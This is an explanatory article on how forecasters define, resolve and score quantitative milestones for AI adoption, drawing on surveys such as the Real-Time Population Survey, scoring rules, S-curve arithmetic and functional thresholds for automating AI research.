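# Quantitative milestones for AI adoption: how forecasters choose, define and test them

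## What an adoption milestone is and how a forecast on it is settled

An adoption milestone is a stated level of artificial intelligence (AI) use in a stated population, by a stated measure, that forecasters can predict and later check. A rough example is "Half of US firms will be using AI by the end of 2027." Economists, companies and governments follow such milestones because the effects of AI on jobs, productivity and investment depend partly on how quickly people adopt it, and because looser predictions ("AI will soon be everywhere") cannot be judged true or false. Researchers ask panels of experts about milestones, and public forecasting websites let anyone make a forecast. When the date arrives, someone looks up the figure, declares the answer and scores the forecasts against it.

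That last step goes wrong when the people who wrote the question and the people who answered it had different quantities in mind, which could easily happen with the first attempt above.

### The parts of a milestone

A milestone that anyone can check has seven parts. It needs a thing to count (such as firms that use AI or hours of work done with its help), a total to divide the count by, a population, a period over which use counts, a source for the figure, a threshold at which the milestone is reached, and a date. "Half of US firms by the end of 2027" supplies some of these. It leaves open whether a firm counts as using AI if one employee used a chatbot once, whether the use must fall within the past two weeks or can be at any time, and which survey will be used to settle the forecast.

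Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* is a question on a public forecasting site about US businesses in April 2026. It is settled by the Ramp AI Index, which the payments company Ramp publishes. The first figure Ramp reports counts, even if it is later revised, and the downloadable data are used if rounding on the chart leaves any doubt. The question also gave forecasters a baseline (normally the latest known value of the measure) of 40.1%, for April 2025. It has eleven bands instead of a single threshold, but adding the chances of the bands above a threshold gives the chance of reaching it. At one point the crowd gave the five bands from 50% upwards chances of 25, 13, 5, 2 and 1%, which makes a 46% chance that adoption would reach half of businesses. Adoption is defined in Ramp's method, not in the question, so a forecaster who skips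 the method doesn't know what the figure counts.

The choice of total and population can change the figure a lot. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys for the end of 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI, and about 41% of the labor force used generative AI at work. About 54% of the labor force worked at firms that used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and 78% worked at firms that used AI of some kind. All four are reasonable measures of AI adoption in the United States. Much of the gap between 18% and 78% probably comes from counting workers instead of firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of US firms but have 56% of the jobs, and the largest firms adopt AI the most.

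The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a biweekly federal survey of firms. In November 2025, its question was widened from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

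### Capability, adoption and effect

People often mistake AI capability or effect for adoption. Capability is what AI can do, adoption is what people do with it, and effect is the resulting change in output or employment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three in its questions for LEAP, the recurring expert survey it is named after. One capability question is about the best score that any AI model reaches on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An adoption question is about the percentage of US work hours that generative AI assists, and an effect question is about the change in the number of white-collar jobs.

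The gaps between AI's capability, use and effects can be wide. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the tasks seen in Claude's traffic with existing ratings of which job tasks an LLM could in theory make at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, while observed use covered 33%. Authorizing drug refills, for instance, was rated fully feasible, but the researchers had not observed Claude doing it. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations may have slowed.

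The 33% excludes use of rival products and gives only half weight to tasks that people do with Claude's help rather than hand over entirely. The capability ratings are also old, reflecting the LLMs of early 2023. Still, anyone who read the 94% as a measure of adoption would have overstated it nearly threefold.

### Breadth and intensity of use

Adoption has two dimensions, breadth and intensity. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use AI at all within a given period. Intensity is how much those users use it, measured, for example, by the share of work hours in which they use it.

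Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week. Sixty have tried AI at some point, and forty used it this week, for four hours each. AI adoption at the firm is 60% if it means the share of workers who have ever tried AI, 40% if it means the share who used it this week, and 4% if it means the share of this week's working hours spent using it.

| What "adoption" counts | Calculation | Result |
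|---|---|---|
| Workers who have ever tried AI | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Workers who used AI this week | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Hours worked with AI this week | (40 × 4) ÷ (100 × 40) | 4% |

Suppose someone had asked in January whether AI adoption at the firm would reach 50% by this week. The answer is yes if adoption means having tried AI, but no if it means weekly use. If it means hours of use, the firm is far short of 50%. Even people who agree on all the facts about the firm cannot settle the question, because it does not state what to count.

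The three figures can also change separately. If the forty users double their time with AI, the share of hours rises to 8% and the other two figures don't change. If the twenty workers who had tried AI and dropped it start using it again for one in every hundred hours they work, weekly use rises from 40% to 60%, but the share of hours rises only from 4% to 4.2%.

In real surveys, whether a milestone has been reached can also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. According to Real-Time Population Survey figures cited by Allen, 40.7% of US workers in November 2025 used generative AI at work at all, 35.2% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had done so daily. The first two measures had already passed a 25% milestone, while daily use was less than halfway to it.

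Company records allow a cleaner split. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. They take weekly active users per employee as the measure of breadth, and messages per employee as a measure of total volume. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

messages per employee = (active users per employee) × (messages per active user)

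Volume therefore rises when more people log on or when the same people write more. Messages per active user measures intensity only loosely, because a request for a synonym and a request for a full report each count as one message. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, output in tokens (the word fragments a model produces) grew roughly fourfold by March 2026. A milestone based on the number of adopting firms would not have reflected that growth.

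AI can also be widely adopted but lightly used, with little visible effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted around the end of 2025. About 69% of the firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

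### The two forms of question, and quantile forecasts

A question writer can fix the date and ask for the value, as in "What percentage of US workers will use AI daily in 2030?", or fix the value and ask for the date, as in "In what year will that percentage pass 50%?" The live Metaculus question *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* takes the first form. Forecasters there have suggested that people will gradually stop thinking of today's capabilities as AI. If so, a self-reported figure could fall while actual use rises.

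The two forms draw on the same beliefs. Write *A* for the level of use in 2030 and *T* for the year in which use first reaches 50%. If use never falls back, then

P(*A* ≥ 50%) = P(*T* ≤ 2030)

and a forecaster who answers one form has partly answered the other. If use can fall back, the equality fails. A measure might touch 51% in 2028 and stand at 48% in 2030, so the question writer has to choose between "at any time before" and "on the date".

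Surveys of AI researchers use a variant with probabilities, mostly for capability milestones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year (the "fixed-years" framing), and half estimated the year by which it would do so with a given probability ("fixed-probabilities"). A consistent forecaster's answers to both would lie on one curve, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported framing effects on all its prediction questions and found no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate forecasts.

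A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Many surveys therefore collect a quantile forecast, a set of values that the outcome will fall below with stated probabilities, typically 25%, 50% and 75%. Someone who answers 10%, 20% and 35% for the share of work hours in 2030 sees one chance in four that the share ends below 10%, an even chance that it ends below 20%, and one chance in four that it ends above 35%. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to these values to estimate the probability of passing a given threshold. The choice of curve makes a modest difference for a threshold of 25%, but a threshold of 50% lies well beyond the forecaster's highest value, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Murphy and colleagues, who fit such curves, warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

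### Resolution criteria and fallbacks

Resolution criteria are the written rules that fix which source, definition and date decide the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to define terms even at the risk of pedantry, to prefer numbers that a reliable body publishes regularly, and to specify units and times. They also recommend asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer, a test they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The January question about the invented firm fails this test, because a clairvoyant who could see all sixty people, all forty and every hour would still have to ask which of them counts.

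Much of the trouble with forecasting questions comes from ordinary words. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured meat product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the bettors had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to step in. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools, then dropped the question from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. The background material may have added to the confusion, because the question was about hours of use but the figures provided were about how many students used AI: 75% of students worldwide had used AI tools, and 49% used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly.

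Even a well-defined question needs a decision about whether forecasters are predicting what the named source will report or the "true answer". Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells moderators to check which one the author wants, and to assume the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise. The two can differ when the source publishes an error or changes its method. The Ramp question uses the first published figure in either case. Under the true-answer policy, the author should list fallback sources to use if the first one fails.

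The LEAP question on work hours is to be settled by a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but it has several fallbacks. If no new edition appears, the survey's organizers pick a comparable study, preferably a national survey of hours assisted by generative AI. If the study gives only a range, they take the average, so 1.6% to 6.6% would become 4.1%. If no acceptable study exists, the panelists estimate the current value themselves, and their estimate becomes the answer. This is a panel-vote resolution, which settles a question by the judgment of a future panel of experts. It allows the question to be settled without a study, but it means forecasters are predicting their colleagues' opinion in 2030 and only indirectly the hours.

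### Scoring

Once the answer is known, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. Forecasting organizations want a rule that is *proper*, which means that people get their best score on average by reporting what they actually believe. The obvious rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance averages 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

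The Brier score, which Murphy and colleagues use for questions about probabilities, removes the incentive by squaring the error. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A forecaster who puts 99% on the wrong answer gets −4.6, and one who puts 99.9% on it gets −6.9.

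Quantile forecasts need a scoring rule that can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is above the outcome and 0.25 for each point it is below. If a forecaster gives 10% as that quantile, the penalty is 3 if the outcome is 6% but only 1 if it is 14%. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by choosing a value they think the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below. The weights are reversed for the 75% quantile and equal for the median.

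When a question is vague, a forecast's score depends on how the judges interpret it, whichever scoring rule they use. Suppose that in January a forecaster gave an 80% chance that adoption at the invented firm would reach 50%. If the judges count workers who have ever tried AI, the milestone is met and the forecast scores 0.04. If they count weekly users, the milestone is missed and the same forecast scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about the firm could get by giving a 50% chance.

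## Choosing the measure and the threshold

A milestone can be clear and still not be worth forecasting. "At least one US firm will use AI in 2027" has a definite answer, but everybody already knows it. A useful milestone has to bear on a decision that someone will make, and people with rival views have to expect different answers. A source that will still exist on the closing date has to measure it repeatedly. The figure has to be hard to inflate, and the world can't have already passed the threshold.

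### The five tests

Companies can publish figures without saying what they would do about them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics of how far AI is taking over AI research and development (R&D) and with what effects, including how researchers spend their time and how much AI-produced work has defects. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures of this kind, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a value at which it would limit the use of AI in research. Until a company does so, its safety staff have no definite action to take in response to a forecast that, for example, AI will write 80% of its code next year.

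Researchers can also estimate how useful a question would be. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the events that would change their minds into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much the answer would change their forecast of extinction. In its simplest form, a question's "value of information" is the size of the change a forecaster expects, averaged over the possible answers according to their probability. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%. A question with even odds, whose answer would move that figure to 5% or 15%, has an expected shift of five points. A question about an event that has a 1% chance of happening, but would raise the figure to 60%, has an expected shift of only one point.

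The interview questions due to close in 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI), which is close to an adoption measure. Learning its answer would reduce the forecasters' uncertainty by an estimated 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. Both reductions are small and rest on eight people's guesses about how they would react to the answers. Still, popularity looks like a poor guide to which questions are worth asking.

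A milestone helps us choose between rival camps only if they give it different probabilities. If one camp gives it a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%, reaching it triples the odds that the first camp is right, and missing it halves them. If both give it 90%, those odds stay the same whether or not it is reached.

A measure also has to keep working as AI improves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI models can quickly max out a benchmark, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Experiments can also become less reliable. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. This problem will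 probably get worse as more people rely on AI.

People who know their usage is being counted can raise the count without doing anything useful. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees' monthly counts bunched at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later revised its incentives and halved the target. Queries fell by 30%, but about nine-tenths of the drop came from repeated and off-task queries, and sales staff sold 7% more a month. Anyone measuring adoption by query counts would have seen a large fall, even though the number of useful queries had barely changed. Amazon has had a similar problem and has told its engineers that AI usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop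 ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

People may disagree about whether a milestone has already been reached. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. To avoid a milder version of this problem, McCaslin and colleagues adjusted their thresholds whenever a yes or a no looked almost certain.

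### Where the tests conflict

People have a reason to inflate a figure that bears on a decision. The medical device company's query count was probably a better guide to AI use before the company set a target for it. A forecaster can look for a figure that nobody's pay or reputation depends on, but managers are less likely to act on it.

The most important questions can also take the longest to settle. *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls this the "rigor-relevance" trade-off, and warns that by the time events settle a question it may be too late to act. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and their robots could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. This milestone separates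 their views sharply, but it may take a decade or more to settle. Cotra suggests forecasting weaker versions, such as how many people a population of AI systems would still need. She raises the possibility of a few thousand, while Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions.

The easiest measure to take may also lack a clear threshold. The AI Futures Project compares three measures for predicting when AI will take over coding: the length of task that AI can complete (its "time horizon"), the speed-up that AI gives programmers (their "uplift"), and the leading AI company's revenue. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but the forecasters don't know what length, if any, would mean that AI had taken over. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability. The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what value would count, even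 though estimates of it vary widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, far above the result of METR's study.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly. For example, they would worry more about AI's growing role in high-stakes decisions if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

### Round numbers and functional thresholds

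Round-number thresholds such as 10%, 50% and 90% are easy to remember, and anyone can check them against a published figure. But nothing in particular happens to a company when AI's share of its code passes 50%, or 90%, the figure in one well-known prediction. A functional threshold instead marks a change in how a system works, such as the point at which it could keep running without people.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three functional thresholds: adequacy, parity and supremacy. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could produce something, however badly, with no humans. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because output would fall to zero without farm workers, even though tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what farmers can grow. A sector reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing all the people would, although people may still do many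 of the tasks better. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. In 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been shocked if it already had. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. She expected production to follow as companies used AI in more places and built enough robots.

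*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Redwood's own medians are later, at early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production, although its version of production parity includes the ability to win wars. It also makes the comparison more exact by specifying that losing the AI means going back to the AI of 2020.

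The gap between two milestones' median dates tends to overstate the expected wait between them. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these delays add up, which pushes the later median out. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work are about 3.5 years apart, but it expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The 2.5-year gap between Cotra's medians probably overstates the wait too.

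Forecasters can learn more about how far AI still depends on people from functional thresholds than from round numbers. But functional thresholds are much harder to check, because no company will fire all its researchers to test whether AI can manage without them. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone being sure that it has, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

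Functional thresholds still involve arbitrary numbers. Earlier in 2026, Cotra defined the full automation of AI R&D as the point at which firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she called "pretty arbitrary". Redwood Research sets the limit at about 5%. It gave that stricter milestone perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028, compared with 30% for research parity, so in this case the choice made little difference to the forecast.

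### Stages of adoption in usage logs

A firm can use its usage logs to look for functional change without laying anyone off. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) divides adoption into five stages and proposes numerical thresholds for them.

| Stage | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access to the AI tool but has not used it |
| Attempt | Has used it at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least 3 different weeks |
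| Transform | Active in at least 6 weeks, with at least 60% of sessions running to 12 or more turns and at least 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Meets the Transform thresholds and has been active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

In the last stage, people rely on AI so steadily that losing it would disrupt their output. Young tested the stages on simulated workforces of 167 people. At least 98% became regular users both in a healthy workforce and in one whose members used AI often but only for short exchanges, so a count of active users would not have distinguished the two. About a quarter of the healthy workforce reached the Transform or Embed stage, and nobody in the other did.

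Young designed the simulated failures and the thresholds together, so the test shows only that software can compute the stages from logs, not that 12 turns or 60% of sessions marks a real change in anyone's work. Young calls the thresholds unvalidated and asks for data from real firms. Some also look easy to meet artificially, since an employee under pressure to reach Transform could stretch a short exchange to 12 turns. The method also fails for AI agents that run on a schedule, because a firm that hands a whole process over to them sends fewer prompts, just as it would if it had given up on AI.

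### What a definition costs in time

A change of definition can move the date of a milestone by years. To estimate the effect, suppose that adoption follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *p* is the share at time *t*, *t₀* is the date at which it reaches 50%, and *r* sets the speed. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then exp(*r*(*t* − *t₀*)). Taking the natural logarithm gives the "logit":

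logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] = r(t − t₀)

The logit therefore rises in a straight line, by *r* a year, and the odds double every ln(2)/*r* years.

Now suppose that one measure of adoption reads *a* today, another reads *b*, and both follow S-curves with the same *r*. The first will reach a threshold *c* in [logit(*c*) − logit(*a*)]/*r* years and the second in [logit(*c*) − logit(*b*)]/*r* years. Switching from the first measure to the second therefore brings the crossing date forward by

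[logit(b) − logit(a)]/r

years. A negative result means a delay. The threshold has dropped out, so the shift is the same for 10%, 50% or 90%.

In the invented firm of 100 workers, if the odds on each of the three measures double every year (*r* = 0.69), the measures reach 50% at very different times.

| Measure | Share today | Odds today | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who have ever tried AI | 60% | 3 to 2 | 7 months ago |
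| Workers who used AI this week | 40% | 2 to 3 | in 7 months |
| Hours worked with AI this week | 4% | 1 to 24 | in 4 years 7 months |

The odds for weekly use are 16 times the odds for hours. That is four doublings, so at one doubling a year, switching from weekly use to hours delays the milestone by four years. If the odds doubled every six months, the delay would be two years.

Cotra warns that when a milestone is only a few years away, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The formula suggests that this is partly because changing the definition shifts the date by a fixed number of years, which lengthens a short wait proportionally more. At the invented firm, the shift makes the wait nearly eight times as long.

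### Where the formula fails

Many measures have a ceiling below 100%. If AI can help with at most 60% of the firm's working hours, the share of hours takes just over six years to reach 50% at the same *r*. If the ceiling is 45%, the share never reaches 50%.

The ceiling matters even for AI that could in principle do everything. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models the share of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated as an S-curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding levels off slightly above 100%, so AI automates the last coding task on a definite date. A forecaster asked when AI will do all coding could answer "never" under METR's assumption and give a year under the AI Futures Project's.

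The rate *r* can also change. METR's curve depends on effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), because METR reasons that each gain in capability lets AI take over a constant fraction of the remaining work. METR's assumptions for January 2026 imply that the odds double every 5 to 14 months, but METR also assumes that computing power will grow more slowly from 2029, which would slow the doubling. The AI Futures Project expects the doubling to speed up as AI takes over more coding. The Census Bureau's share of firms was roughly flat between December 2025 and May 2026. When a measure is flat, *r* is near zero and the formula gives no sensible date.

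Two measures need not rise together. Young cites tracking data on more than 120,000 workers, in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. If firms first sign people up and only later change how they work, the share of hours will rise slowly at first and then catch up, so a single *r* will give the wrong gap.

### Shares near 0% and 100%

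When a share is near 0% or 100%, a small change in it can reflect a lot of movement. On an S-curve, a rise from 1% to 2% takes about as long as a rise from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. Small errors also matter more when the share is low. If one non-user in fifty ticks the wrong box in a survey, a true figure of 2% is recorded as 4%. At the invented firm's rate of growth, that error shifts the forecast by a year.

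Near 100%, the share that people still do is more informative. METR assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that only the human ones take time. If AI has automated a fraction *f* of the work, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

A project that used to take 100 hours takes 50 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 1 when it does 99%. Automating the first 50% doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. "People do less than 1% of the work" is therefore a better milestone than "AI does nearly all the work", because it focuses on the share left to people, which limits the speed.

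The AI Futures Project's coding forecast shows how the odds of automation can be used to estimate when AI will reach a threshold. It tracks uplift minus one, which under METR's formula equals those odds, *f*/(1 − *f*). Its target is a functional threshold called the Automated Coder, meaning AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. One of the forecasters estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

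The project's full model gives a median of 32 for the uplift needed, rather than 20, which would add three and a half months. As shares of work automated, 20 and 32 are about 95% and 97%, a difference few people would expect to matter. The starting point matters more, because if current uplift were 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, the Automated Coder would arrive nearly a year later than forecast.

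Even the remaining human share can be misleading. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He also expects that in many jobs a robot will do 99% of the work and a person will have to be there for the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a person to do manual work for a few minutes a day, someone still has to be there, so for physical work the number of people who must be on site may be a better measure than the share of tasks they do.

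## Surveys of people: the share of the population and of work hours

Forecasting when people's use of AI will reach a threshold requires a starting value, which usually comes from a survey. One of the most detailed is the US Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used since August 2024 to track generative AI. By their figures, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in May 2026, and it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. The 62% comes from answers to two yes-or-no questions, but the 6.3% is the midpoint of a wide range, and the true share of work hours could be less than half that.

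### The sample and the questions

Each quarter about 5,000 adults fill in the RPS online. They belong to the survey company Qualtrics's panel of about 15 million people and earn between $1.65 and $2.75 per survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, 2025). People who take online surveys for money are not a random sample of the country, and they may be more comfortable with technology than most. To reduce this bias, the researchers set targets for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, then give extra weight to groups that are still underrepresented. They also copy many questions from the Current Population Survey, the government survey behind the official unemployment rate, to check their figures on jobs, hours and pay against official ones. The figures match well, but this doesn't guarantee that the survey's estimates of AI use are accurate.

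The AI questions start with a definition of generative AI as a type of AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Employed people then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and everyone answers a similar question about use outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user. Neither question specifies a time period, so a person who last opened ChatGPT two months ago may well say yes.

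In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) put the overall adoption rate at 54.6% for August 2025, ten percentage points higher than a year earlier. Their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows 61.8% for May 2026. In S-curve terms, the odds of adoption doubled in the 21 months from August 2024. According to a companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026.

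The at-work rate fell from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% that November, then recovered. The November survey had about 3,700 workers, so even in a perfectly random sample, chance could move the result by about 1.5 points either way. An error of that size can decide the outcome of a forecasting question whose threshold is close to the current rate.

### A question order that hid users

Bick and colleagues first published a rate of 39% for August 2024. They later revised it to 44.6% because they found a fault in the order of their questions.

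The survey behind *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* used to ask people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the other AI questions. In August 2025 the researchers gave a random group of respondents this version and asked the rest straight away whether they used generative AI. Those who said no could choose never having heard of it as a reason. According to the paper's online appendix, the share who had heard of generative AI was 79.6% in the old version and 88.4% in the new one. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old version had been missing users as well as non-users. The researchers suspect that some people denied knowing about generative AI to finish the survey faster. They reweighted the 2024 results to correct for this, which raised the usage rates by about five or six percentage points.

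A forecaster who compared the 54.6% for August 2025 with the original 39% would have seen a rise of nearly 16 points in a year, more than a third of it due to the correction. The researchers had checked their results in December 2024 by putting their AI questions to a different online panel, in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, and got 40.7%, against 39.6% in the RPS. That was good evidence that the choice of panel made little difference, but it couldn't have exposed the fault in the questions, because both panels had answered the same ones.

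### From days and minutes to a share of work hours

To estimate intensity, the RPS asks workers on how many workdays they used generative AI last week: none, one, more than one, or every workday. It then asks how much of each such day went on "actively using" it, and offers four answers: under 15 minutes, up to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. It also collects the number of days and hours they worked. For each worker,

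AI share of hours = (days of use × hours of use per day) ÷ hours worked

Respondents answer in ranges, so Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, use the lowest and highest values that fit the answers to calculate lower and upper bounds for the share of work hours spent using AI. Their example is someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on more than one day but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each of those days. The lower bound is two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week's work hours, and the upper bound is four days of one hour, or 10%.

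Adding up these figures for November 2024, they found that AI assisted between 6.0% and 24.9% of the hours of people who had used it that week. Everyone else counts as zero. They initially put the share of workers who had used it at 21.7%, so the range for all work hours was

0.217 × 6.0% = 1.3% to 0.217 × 24.9% = 5.4%

Correcting for the question order raised the share of users to 26.4%. If users' own range stayed the same, the result becomes

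0.264 × 6.0% = 1.6% to 0.264 × 24.9% = 6.6%

This is the range behind LEAP's question on work hours.

The range reflects the width of the answer brackets, not sampling error, so only finer brackets would narrow it, not a larger sample. In August 2024 the top bracket was "more than an hour", and the answers gave a range of 0.5% to 3.5%, as reported in VentureBeat's *generative ai adoption surpasses early pc and internet usage study finds*. The top of that range is seven times the bottom. With the brackets that the researchers added in November, it is about four times the bottom.

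### What the midpoint hides

The researchers publish the hours as a quarterly series. According to the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, they report only the midpoint of the two bounds, which was 4.1% for November 2024.

The answers give no reason to think the midpoint is more likely than other values in the range. The midpoint also tends to be high, because the upper bound combines the most days with the most hours per day. In the researchers' example, the midpoint is 2.25 hours of AI use, but multiplying the middle of each answer (three days by 37.5 minutes per day) gives just under 1.9 hours.

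The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use AI. We can roughly reconstruct the distribution of use from the published answers for November 2024 if we assume that everyone works five eight-hour days a week.

| Use of AI for work last week | Share of workers | AI share of their hours | Points added to the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 0% | 0 |
| One workday | 7.7% | 0.9–3.6% | 0.1–0.3 |
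| More than one, but not all | 9.6% | 2.5–18.7% | 0.2–1.8 |
| Every workday | 9.1% | 17.6–47.9% | 1.6–4.4 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 1.9% and 6.4%, close to the 1.6% and 6.6% above. Daily users are 9% of workers but account for at least two-thirds of the assisted hours. About 2% of all workers used AI for more than four hours every day, and they account for roughly half of the low total and a third of the high one. In a sample of 3,700 workers that is fewer than 80 people, so the national figure depends heavily on how accurately they estimated their own time.

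One piece of outside evidence favors the midpoint of 4.1%. Workers also estimate how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI, and in November 2024 the time saved came to 1.4% of all work hours. If AI assisted 4.1% of hours, each assisted hour saved about 20 minutes. If it assisted 1.6%, each saved more than 50 minutes, which is hard to believe. At 6.6%, each saved about 13 minutes. The researchers' own calculation, which gives more weight to higher-paid workers, implies that AI raised productivity by 30% during the hours people used it, close to the 27% average from several randomized experiments. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

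### More users, about as much use each

The newest figures show growth on every measure.

| Generative AI in the RPS | November 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it at all | 46.3% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 31.0% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| Work hours it assisted (midpoint) | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

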